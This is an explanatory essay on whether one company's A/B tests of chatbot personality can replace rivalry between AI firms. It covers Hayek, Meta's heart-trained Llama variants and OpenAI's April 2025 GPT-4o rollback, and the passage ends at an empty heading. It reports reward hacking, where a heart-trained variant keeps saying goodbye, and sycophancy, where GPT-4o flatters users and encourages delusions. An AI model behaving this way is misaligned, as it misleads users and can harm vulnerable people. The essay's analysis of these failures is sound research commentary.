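# Can A/B tests of AI personality inside one company replace diversity between companies?

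## Personality tests inside one company and rivalry between companies

An AI model's personality is the consistent way it answers people: its tone, warmth, readiness to agree or object, and the values its answers express. Given the same business plan, one model responds with praise and another with a question about where the money will come from. Developers set this personality partly on purpose and partly through what they choose to measure, and in a popular product it reaches a great many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, when its developer, OpenAI, conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that "a single default can't capture every preference".

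Nobody knows in advance which AI personality serves people best. A company can build several versions of its model, show them to different users and keep the version that does best. Alternatively, several companies can each release the model they believe in, and users can move between them. Whether tests inside one company could replace rivalry between companies depends on what the tests measure and what a company can learn from its own customers.

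### How a company sets and tests a personality

A language model first learns from large amounts of text, and its personality takes shape afterwards, in post-training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI does this. Engineers first train the model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines several of these scores, called reward signals, including ones for whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each signal shapes the model's personality.

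A small change to the signals or their weights produces a slightly different model, or variant. Companies compare variants with A/B tests. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, practitioners from Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn, describes the procedure. Software randomly assigns each user to version A or version B, keeps the user on that version at every visit, and logs what the user does. The company then estimates the effect of B by subtracting the average of a chosen measure among A users from its average among B users.

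The company running the test must still choose what to measure, such as engagement or retention. Engagement is how much people use a product, such as how long they talk to it or on how many days. Retention is the share of users who come back after a set time. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) distinguishes between the two. It says OpenAI cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly.

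Both measures are proxies, easy-to-measure substitutes for what one wants to know, and a proxy can be misleading. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) gives the example of a search engine that gets worse. People need more attempts to find an answer, so the number of searches goes up and the engine's market share looks healthier for a while, but later the users leave. Kohavi and Longbotham consider repeat visits a much better measure for a search engine. They say the hard part of A/B testing is finding something that a company can measure within about two weeks and that still predicts its long-term goals.

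### Competition as a way of finding things out

The best-known argument for leaving discovery to rivals comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1968 lecture "Competition as a Discovery Procedure" (English translation 2002). Hayek complained that economists had studied competition under assumptions that would make it pointless. If anyone already knew which goods people want and who can make them most cheaply, competition would be wasted effort. People hold races and examinations because they don't know in advance who will do best. Hayek saw competition as a procedure for discovering facts that would otherwise "remain unknown or at least would not be used".

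Hayek then contrasted markets with organisations, where only the managers' knowledge can affect decisions and every member has to serve a single ranking of goals. A market can draw on the knowledge of everyone who takes part, and it serves their different and conflicting goals. Discoveries also spread through a market, because the few people who succeed with something new force the others to imitate them.

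For AI, the unknown fact is what character serves people well in a machine they consult every day. Companies that decide independently will try different answers, and some of those answers will look foolish to the rest of the industry until users take them up. The differences among these companies' models are between-firm diversity, as distinct from the within-firm variety among one company's variants. Some writers on AI already lean towards Hayek's view. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) favours a decentralised ecosystem or market with many kinds of authority over AI, and Rinehart (2026), in *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*, argues that competitive pressure has pushed companies to build better tools for checking how their models behave.

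The analogy with ordinary markets is loose, though. Hayek's discoveries spread largely through prices, but users don't pay a separate price for candour in a chatbot. A rival company can see that users stay or leave, but it must guess why. Discovery also doesn't guarantee benefit. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013), a reappraisal of Hayek, argues that the unpredictability of innovation undermines the optimistic conclusion, because nobody can assume that unforeseeable consequences will serve the common good.

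Hayek admitted that no one can verify the merits of competition in the cases where it matters, because that would require knowing beforehand everything there was to discover. He therefore judged the market against the available alternatives rather than an unattainable ideal. That standard is also fair for comparing A/B tests inside one company with competition between companies. In 1968, the alternative he had in mind was central direction by people who lacked the relevant knowledge. An AI company that runs experiments differs because its managers do receive the reactions of millions of users, as numbers. However, the managers still decide which variants to build and which numbers matter.

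### The substitution claim

It takes four premises to argue that A/B tests inside one company can replace diversity between companies as a way to discover good model personalities.

1. Variation: one company's variants cover the range that independent companies would try.
2. Selection: the signals that the company measures track what is good for users.
3. Judgement: the company reads the results well and corrects its errors.
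4. Exit: users lose nothing important if every variant has the same owner.

A company has to create different personalities before an A/B test can compare them. If no one at the company thinks of a model that declines to give comfort, or a manager rejects the idea as embarrassing, the test will never show that some users would have been better off with it.

OpenAI has expressed the optimistic view of selection, that people coming back "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This is plausible for someone who wants help reading lab results, but less clearly true for a lonely person at night, who may return for reasons that have little to do with being better off.

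A company can have good data and still make a bad decision. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, to a version that had done well in A/B tests but flattered users. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI acknowledged that it is "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

The exit premise is more about power than information. Even if a company tested every personality worth testing and interpreted all the results correctly, its users would still depend on its continued willingness to act on them. If it changed its mind, they would have no other company to switch to.

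### Why the claim is attractive

Market shares are poor evidence about personality. People may switch chatbots because they prefer the new one's manner, or because it is cheaper, better at writing code, or already installed on their phones. An A/B test removes this confusion by assigning users at random, so the two groups differ systematically only in the version they see. Kohavi and colleagues give an example of how comparisons without random assignment can mislead. Subscribers to Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages and crashes cancel less often, because heavy users run into more errors and also tend to keep their subscriptions.

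Tests are also fast and cheap. In 2012 an employee of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, proposed a longer headline for advertisements, and the idea sat in a backlog for more than six months. When a developer finally tested it, after a few days' work, revenue rose so sharply that it set off an automatic alarm within hours. The change increased revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. Kohavi and colleagues note that Bing runs over 10,000 experiments a year and that a simple change brings a gain of that size only once every few years. Still, a new company needs a model, staff and customers before it learns anything. If its idea is bad, all its customers get the bad product, whereas a failed variant in a test reaches only a small group of users for a short time.

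The people who run these experiments also share Hayek's starting point, that nobody can pick the winner beforehand. Kohavi and Longbotham report that only a third of the ideas tested on Microsoft's experimentation platform improved the measures they were meant to improve, and they count recognizing that "we are poor at assessing the value of ideas" among the conditions for testing well. This ignorance is as much a reason to run experiments as to have competition, so someone who accepts Hayek's premise could still prefer tests inside one company to rivalry between companies.

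No company can A/B test the existence of competitors, which would be the decisive experiment. Kohavi and colleagues point out that a firm cannot A/B test a merger, because the merger and its absence cannot both happen at the same time, and the same is true of competitors. A company can learn from tests on its own users that they prefer B to A, but not what a rival would have built.

### Who has come near to defending it

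Nobody appears to have defended in full the claim that A/B tests of AI personality inside one company can replace diversity between companies. The claim is a reconstruction from arguments for weaker claims.

The source nearest in form is *Experimentation and Causal Inference Meet the Knowledge Problem* (2020), a blog post about firms in general. It starts from Hayek's observation that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among many people. Prices bring that knowledge together in a market, but not inside a firm. Drawing on Jim Manzi's book *Uncontrolled*, the post argues that firms can instead mimic the market's trial and error through repeated experiments. But it concedes that experiments "cannot perfectly emulate" the feedback that prices give, and that a firm usually has only a few plans while a market has many. The smaller number of plans bears directly on the variation premise.

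Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, go further on theory. They ask when a headquarters should control assets that local managers could own instead, as in a chain of cafés. Two quantities matter in their simplest model. One, λ, is the factor by which joint direction from the centre multiplies the return on a manager's effort. The other, α, is the share of the uncoordinated return that a manager could secure without headquarters. Central ownership is sure to produce more in total when

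λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager alone could secure a fifth of the return, coordination must raise the return by more than 60% for the condition to hold. But as long as only the manager knows local tastes, the gains from coordination can't be achieved and she should own the café, as Hayek concluded. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that powerful AI turns such knowledge into data that headquarters can store and use, and lets headquarters process far more of it. Both changes favour central control and larger firms.

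A chatbot company is well placed to benefit, since its users describe what they want in their own words. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model who should control productive assets, and they take what counts as output as given. With personalities, much of the task is to discover what counts as a good result. They also acknowledge that predictions of what consumers want work less well when preferences are highly idiosyncratic, and preferences about whom one likes to talk to surely are.

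### Testing variants and offering them

A company can test its variants or offer them, and it matters a good deal which of these a defender of the claim means. In testing, the company picks one variant and gives it to everyone. In offering, it keeps several available and users choose. *4 lessons from economic selection*, an essay on business strategy, has an old example of each. The credit card company Capital One sent out perhaps 300 different mailings, varying such things as the letter and the envelope colour, and used response rates to choose the standard one. Sony put hundreds of versions of the Walkman on the market and dropped the ones that buyers didn't want.

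AI companies have mostly worked like Capital One. OpenAI described testing many small adjustments separately and then combining them into a single updated model. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues more generally that the usual process from training to product rewards one coherent set of responses and smooths over disagreement among the people whose judgements went into it. ChatGPT's menu of preset personalities is one exception.

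Suppose 60% of users do better with a warm model and 40% do better with a blunt one, by equal amounts. A test that compares averages will correctly pick the warm model as better on average, but this leaves 40% of users with the model that suits them less. If both models were available, every user could have the one that suits them better.

An experiment by Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, supports the same conclusion. They generated 100 rewordings of an instruction to judge as an ordinary person would, and had one small OpenAI model score 1,000 moral scenarios under each. The target was the same model's scores under the original wording. In a parallel experiment with film ratings, the target was the average rating by real viewers. The best weighted combination of the 100 variants had about 52% less error than the best single variant on the moral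 scenarios, and over 70% less on the films. This gives some support to the variation premise, since even rewording one prompt varied the model's judgements usefully, although the moral target was easy because it came from the same model. But the gain came from combining the variants, and a company that ships only the winner of its test discards the others. A user with access to several can still compare them.

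Offering therefore strengthens the substitution claim on variation, and it makes the company's own selection somewhat less important because users pick for themselves. It does little for exit. At its limit, offering gives each user a separate personality. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies this case mathematically. In its model, several AI providers with their own interests fit their conversational policies to individual users, who then choose the provider that serves them best. If the providers' interests jointly reflect each user's closely enough, every user ends up nearly as well off as with a perfectly aligned model that knew only what all the providers know. This result depends on rivalry between providers. Earlier work cited in the paper found that a lone sender who can address each listener privately can tailor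 what it discloses to exploit each one.

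## How user reactions become a change in a model's personality

Companies seldom publish how they turn user reactions into a new version of a chatbot, but Meta has. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's Llama model to earn more heart emojis from users of the company's chatbot, Meta AI. They chose hearts as their signal, collected examples, and trained a reward model, a separate model that predicts how likely an answer is to get a heart. They combined that prediction with other rewards to train new variants, ran an A/B test on Meta AI users, and then had to interpret the result.

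### Choosing a signal

In ordinary post-training, paid annotators compare answers according to the company's guidelines. Han and colleagues object that annotators may not care about the same things as everyday users. Users leave plenty of evidence of what they care about, such as thumbs up or down, or whether they return the next day. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) looks at their follow-up messages, such as reports that code failed or requests for a different tone. These messages carry no rating, so a developer first has to infer from the wording whether the answer was good.

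Meta's team chose as its training signal the heart, which users can add by holding a finger on an answer. They wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to read as praise, and related to long-term satisfaction. They admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes".

The researchers used retention as evidence of long-term satisfaction, and counted users as retained if they were active between days 8 and 14 after first use. Their statistical model controlled for how many prompts a user sent on the first day and how often the user generated images. A heart ratio ten percentage points higher on the first day went with 8% higher odds of retention. The same difference in thumbs up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. Odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving, so if one user has a 50% chance of staying, a user with 8% higher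 odds has a chance of about 52%.

These are correlations, so a model that gets more hearts wouldn't necessarily bring more people back. Someone who likes the idea of an AI friend may both give hearts and return. Ten percentage points is also a very large change for a reaction this rare. Users put a heart on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, and the most successful variant raised that rate by 0.028 percentage points. If the ratio means the share of messages with a heart, and if hearts did cause people to stay, an increase of that size would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02%.

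The choice of signal matters because different signals can favour different models. Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, had found this two years earlier. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on whether users kept talking after an answer and whether they pressed the button for a new one. The chatbot, which was not retrained, wrote several answers to each message, usually four, and the app showed the user the one that the reward model scored highest. In A/B tests this method lengthened conversations by up to 70%. One test followed new users for thirty days and compared three reward models with no reward model.

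| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, so a company that looked only at conversation length would have picked it. Chai cared more about retention, but measuring it took a month and a fixed group of users, whereas the team could measure conversation length within twelve hours.

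### Predicting hearts

Users give a heart to only about one answer in a thousand, which is too rare to train a model on directly. A reward model avoids this problem by estimating the chance that a user would give a heart to any given answer.

Han and colleagues took one million examples from real conversations. Each consisted of up to ten turns of history, the latest prompt, the chatbot's answer and a label, y, which was 1 if the user gave a heart and 0 otherwise. The team included extra examples with hearts until these made up 10% of the data, about a hundred times their natural share. They then trained a small Llama model to output a probability p for each answer, adjusting it to reduce the loss

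−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

The loss is small when the reward model predicts a high probability of a heart for an answer that got one, or a low probability for an answer that didn't. An answer with no reaction is labeled 0, so a delighted user who didn't react looks the same in the data as an annoyed one.

The team tested the reward model on 5,000 later conversations. It scored an answer that had received a heart above one that hadn't about 85% of the time. Reward models are often too sensitive to an answer's length, but this one's scores depended on length only slightly.

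The reward model had mostly learned manner. High-scoring answers were warm and empathetic, and many were farewells. The model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues expected it to be useful only for tone or style. It also tended to give refusals lower scores, even when they were justified, because users seldom react to a refusal with a heart. Filtering such cases out of the data barely helped, so the team left them in and relied on a separate safety reward to compensate. A reward model like this is a reasonable tool for a company that wants to know which manner its users enjoy, but a worse one if the manner that serves them well includes telling them no.

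### Mixing the rewards

The heart reward was one of three. For helpfulness, Meta used a reward model that had learned from annotators' choices between pairs of answers. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a wider gap means a surer preference. The safety reward came from a third model, which had learned from annotated answers to prompts designed to draw out harmful content.

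The team trained three variants of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. The heart reward had a weight of 0 in the baseline variant, 0.1 in the "moderate" one and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. During training, the model wrote four answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the training made the highest-scoring answer more likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point. A run consisted of around 10,000 steps with 128 prompts per step, and took one or two days on 256 chips.

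Hearts can't determine these weights, because a company still has to decide how much helpfulness it would give up for one more heart, however many it collects. Meta's researchers tried a few weights and looked at the results.

### The three variants in use

For the A/B test, the team assigned users to the variants at random and gathered at least one million prompts for each variant. They measured helpfulness and safety separately, on fixed sets of prompts.

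| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts from users, against baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret, because only differences between scores have meaning in the Bradley–Terry model. If the scores are well calibrated, the gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive variant would mean that annotators prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. That loss is modest, but so is the absolute gain in hearts, at 280 more per million prompts.

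The most visible change was in personality. Answers became more "positive and bubbly", with more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. When a user expressed gratitude, the baseline wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while the moderate variant wished them a "blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". When a user was unhappy, the baseline offered to listen and asked what was wrong, and the moderate variant did much the same but ended with encouragement and a list of places to get help. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

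The researchers found these changes by reading conversations and by running a program that rates how positive a text is. They say this approach doesn't scale and misses finer changes. These limitations are a particular problem with hearts because users, rather than the researchers, define what the signal rewards. A company can therefore change its model's personality in ways it doesn't notice.

People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. Meta's team noticed that both variants trained on hearts tended to say goodbye and end conversations. They asked only about half as many closing questions, such as whether they could help with anything else. When one user greeted the moderate variant, it replied that it had been nice chatting. The aggressive variant kept saying goodbye, turn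 after turn, to a user who was typing gibberish.

This is reward hacking, which means raising a score by a trick that doesn't deliver what the score was meant to measure. Han and colleagues found it in the aggressive variant but not in the moderate one, even though the moderate variant said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. Others might set the threshold differently. A cheerful farewell is polite at the end of a conversation but annoying in the middle, and a count of hearts doesn't distinguish between the two. Judged by hearts alone, the aggressive variant would have won. Based on other scores and the conversations themselves, the researchers thought the moderate variant struck a healthy balance. They suggest that future training should reward predicted hearts only when an answer already scores high on helpfulness, which would still allow a farewell where the user expects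 one.

So even in this fairly simple case, people chose the personality. The A/B test gave them one number, and they could see what it left out. The judgement premise of the substitution claim depends on people making this choice well every time.

### Whether the gain was luck

When only one answer in a thousand gets a heart, two identical models will collect different numbers of hearts by chance. Han and colleagues check for this with a standard test. Out of N = 1,000,000 prompts each, the baseline got a heart on 0.100% and the aggressive variant on 0.128%, which is 1,000 hearts against 1,280. If both variants were really equally good at getting hearts, the best estimate of their shared rate would be the average, p = 0.00114. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between two groups like these, would be

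√[p(1 − p)(1/N + 1/N)] = √[0.00114 × 0.99886 × 0.000002] ≈ 0.0000477,

or about 48 hearts per million prompts. The test divides the actual difference by this figure:

z = (0.00128 − 0.00100) / 0.0000477 ≈ 5.9.

Chance alone would produce a difference this large, in either direction, about four times in a billion. The moderate variant got 97 extra hearts, which gives a z of about 2.1, and chance would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time.

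The calculation treats every prompt as an independent trial, but the company assigned users to variants, not single prompts. One user who puts a heart on every other message adds many hearts that are not independent of each other, so chance differences are larger than the formula assumes. The true variance would have to be about nine times the calculated one before z for the 28% gain fell below 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, but only 17% higher for the 9.7% gain to miss it.

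Since the team assigned users at random, the aggressive variant almost certainly caused people to give more hearts. But z only measures confidence that the rate of hearts differed. With ten million prompts per variant and the same rates, z would rise to almost 19, and Meta would know no more about whether the extra cheerfulness had helped anyone. The team's other scores don't suggest that it had. Compared with the baseline, the aggressive variant scored lower on helpfulness, had slightly more safety violations, and wrongly refused requests about as often (14.6% against 14.9%).

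### Reactions as a reward and as a gate

A company can use reactions to train a model, as Meta did with the heart reward, or to decide which of its finished variants to release. The same hearts or thumbs can serve both purposes, so the two are easy to confuse, but they put very different amounts of pressure on a model's personality.

When a company uses user reactions as a gate, it picks from a handful of variants that people designed, perhaps for other reasons. If none of them says goodbye too often, picking one can't introduce the habit. Training is a far more thorough search. Each of Meta's training runs picked the best of four answers about a million times across its three rewards, and the process produced a way to get hearts that nobody had proposed.

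Han and colleagues recommend their reward model for both jobs. They took ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which Meta had directly trained to earn hearts, and averaged each one's predicted score over the same 10,000 prompts. They compared these averages with the change in hearts when real users tried the versions. The correlation was 0.95, so Meta could have blocked the versions that lost hearts before releasing them. The researchers say this screening also needs separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because the heart score mainly captures a positive tone. They also warn that slow signals such as retention are much harder to predict this way.

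That correlation comes from models that hadn't been trained on the score. It may not hold when a company uses the same score as both a reward and a gate, because training will already have raised the score by whatever means worked, and a trick that inflates it during training will inflate it again at release. In Meta's experiment, the score still predicted the direction of the change. It rose by 18% for the moderate variant and 33% for the aggressive one, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. But actual hearts may not reveal a trick such as a warm farewell either, if real users like it as much as the reward model predicts. A gate is a better safeguard when it measures something that training didn't reward.

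In practice companies mix the two. For its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training reward, and it also looked at thumbs, among other things, in A/B tests.

Using reactions as a reward also weakens the case that A/B tests can replace diversity between companies, because variants trained on the same signal start to resemble one another before any user compares them. Meta's moderate and aggressive variants applied the same idea at two strengths. A test between them could show how much cheerfulness gets the most hearts, but not whether users would have preferred a drier model.

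### Head-to-head comparisons at OpenAI

Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that OpenAI also asked ChatGPT users to choose between two answers, shown side by side, millions of times a day, and trained GPT-4o on their preferences. OpenAI called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO, internally.

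A comparison has some advantages over a heart. Both answers respond to the same message from the same person, so the choice depends less on the topic or that person's mood. A user who likes both answers but never gives hearts can still express a preference. But the advantage may be smaller than it looks. In a side experiment, Han and colleagues split up the pairs in a public dataset and trained a reward model on single answers labeled good or bad. It was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than a model trained on pairs, and the gap shrank as they added data.

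Comparisons also have biases. Scale AI runs a public leaderboard that occasionally asks people in the middle of a chat to compare an answer from their current model with one from another model chosen at random. According to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, users strongly prefer certain features of style, such as length and formatting. The leaderboard adjusts its scores for these features and for how long the answers take to load. A company that trains on uncorrected choices will teach its model to win comparisons partly through length and formatting.

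OpenAI's method, like Meta's, seems to have changed mainly the model's manner. Schechner and colleagues write that early versions of GPT-4o with heavy training on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked the model. A later *Journal* story, which To Vima reprinted in 2026, cites people involved in the training as saying that staff credited GPT-4o with helping to produce big jumps in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025. Daily user numbers, like market shares, are weak evidence about personality. Still, engineers took the model's success as a reason to keep using the signals in later updates, although some colleagues had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

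In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". A year later, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) cited a report that the company now wanted employees to focus on short-term revenue instead of user growth. A company can change the measure it uses to judge variants whenever its business needs change.

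## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its rollback

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-documented case of a company choosing a chatbot's personality with the help of an A/B test and then regretting it. OpenAI published a short account within days and a fuller one on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation published that November, added information from more than 40 current and former employees.

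### How the flattering version won

By spring 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the people running ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the *Times* that tracking usage had been controversial when he introduced it in early 2023. Until then, the company had cared more about whether its research demonstrations impressed people.

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o from slightly different recipes, hoping to improve its science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They then ran an A/B test on some users with the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. One version, known internally as HH, stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

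The update combined the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

A made-up example shows how changes can pass separate tests and still fail in combination. Suppose a flattering remark costs an answer 2 points on the main reward and earns it 3 points on the thumbs reward. If the thumbs have a weight of w and the main reward a weight of 1 − w, flattery changes the total by

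3w − 2(1 − w) = 5w − 2,

which is positive once w exceeds 0.4. Let w start at 0.2, and let two separate changes each add 0.15 to it. With either change alone, w is 0.35 and flattery still loses a quarter of a point. With both, w is 0.5, flattery gains half a point, and training starts to encourage it.

Thumbs ratings may also be an especially bad guide to flattery because ChatGPT users rate answers to their own prompts. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. For example, someone who has just described their own business plan is unlikely to judge praise for it neutrally.

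### The checks before launch

The A/B test was one of four kinds of check. OpenAI also ran the model on fixed sets of prompts to score its maths, coding, conversation and personality. It tested the model's safety on dangerous requests and sensitive subjects such as suicide, though the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, which the company calls "vibe checks", to catch problems that might not show up in the numbers.

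None of these checks included a test for sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, already included a rule against flattering users. Its researchers were also working on related problems, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. Anthropic, a competitor, had had a sycophancy test since 2022.

The vibe check did find a problem with HH. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team found it too eager to keep conversations going and over-the-top in validating users. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

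OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It says hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, some testers worried more about the change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal review. The difference matters because launching despite a hunch that something was wrong is a more forgivable mistake than launching despite a correct diagnosis.

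The company then had to decide whether to hold back an update that scored well because of its testers' subjective impressions. It launched HH because the users who had tried it liked it. Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, isn't surprised. He estimates that a release like this involves hundreds of signals, and says researchers are used to trusting measurements over gut feelings. Who approved the launch isn't public, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists this among its open questions.

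### From 24 to 29 April

OpenAI began to release HH on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. Friday's entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions "subtle changes" that made the model "more proactive" and better at guiding conversations. This may describe, in kinder terms, the eagerness that had bothered the Model Behavior team. Altman announced on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

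Users complained right away. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Other exchanges were more worrying. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, describes a screenshot in which the model called a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet "incredibly powerful".

OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it considered the problem clear. That day Altman admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying" (Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, 2025). Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman,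 2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published what he said were the old and new versions. The old version included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", which the new one replaced with instructions to be direct and avoid ungrounded flattery.

Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) that new instructions can't undo what a model has learned in training. On Monday, 28 April, OpenAI therefore began to replace HH with the previous version, GG, which took around 24 hours. On Tuesday Altman said that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow later that day. Staff looked for the cause and concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

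### Why the A/B test missed the fault

The test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. Flattery can improve results on all three measures. OpenAI acknowledged that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to reveal sycophancy in enough detail.

An A/B test also measures only the difference between versions. If OpenAI compared HH with the version users already had, as companies usually do, the baseline was GG, which it had released on 27 March. GG was one of the two updates that Altman called too sycophantic. A comparison can't expose a fault that both versions share, and it may make more of the same fault look like an improvement.

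People may also have used HH too briefly to tire of it. OpenAI wrote in its first account that it had focused on short-term feedback and hadn't allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, guessed that this was "a New Coke phenomenon". In 1985 Coca-Cola changed its recipe after drinkers preferred the new one in taste tests, but brought back the old one when customers protested. Piper suggested that users probably prefer a flattering answer in a side-by-side comparison but hate constant flattery. OpenAI hasn't published how long its test ran. If GG was the baseline, the test can't have lasted more than four weeks.

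Averages over all users can hide serious harm to a few. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, its safety team estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Suppose, for illustration, that a company gives each of two versions to 100,000 users, and that one version doubles this rate from 70 people to 140. Even if all 70 extra people abandoned the chatbot, retention would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. If half of all users normally come back, the standard error of the difference in retention is

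√[0.5 × 0.5 × (1/100,000 + 1/100,000)] ≈ 0.0022,

or 0.22 percentage points. The harm would disappear in the noise. But a company that counted the people with such signs would notice it easily, because chance differences between the two counts would typically be only about √(70 + 140) ≈ 14 people.

Retention might even have risen. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who returned daily, for many hours, while ChatGPT encouraged their delusions, and each of them counts as a success in a retention figure. OpenAI wasn't counting such cases directly. Its misuse investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

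The least certain explanation is also the simplest, that the test was wrong about what people liked. According to the *Times*, OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated HH, but people who post complaints aren't a random sample. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of Model Behavior, said afterwards that some users had appreciated the outgoing, emoji-rich personality (VentureBeat, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, 2025). Lambert wonders whether HH was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the test may have measured users' preferences correctly, and OpenAI's mistake was to let those preferences override its own rule against flattery.

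### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI said that the rollback to GG gave users a version with "more balanced behavior". But GG was sycophantic too, as Altman's remark about the last couple of updates implied. According to the *Times*, the company didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

GG had also been popular outside the company. On the day GG was released, Willison (2025) noted in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that it had reached second place on LM Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. OpenAI doesn't own LM Arena, which also ranks competitors' models. GG therefore also did well in a contest between companies, at least when judged by the same kind of vote.

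ChatGPT remained too agreeable for some people through the spring and summer. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These figures aren't specific to GG, and some of the conversations began before its release. According to a *Wall Street Journal* article by Schechner and colleagues, reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), some doctors say that a chatbot's readiness to please can trigger or worsen such crises. OpenAI and others reply that it isn't yet clear how much of a causal role AI plays, or whether the same people would have become ill anyway.

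### What OpenAI promised, and what it has done since

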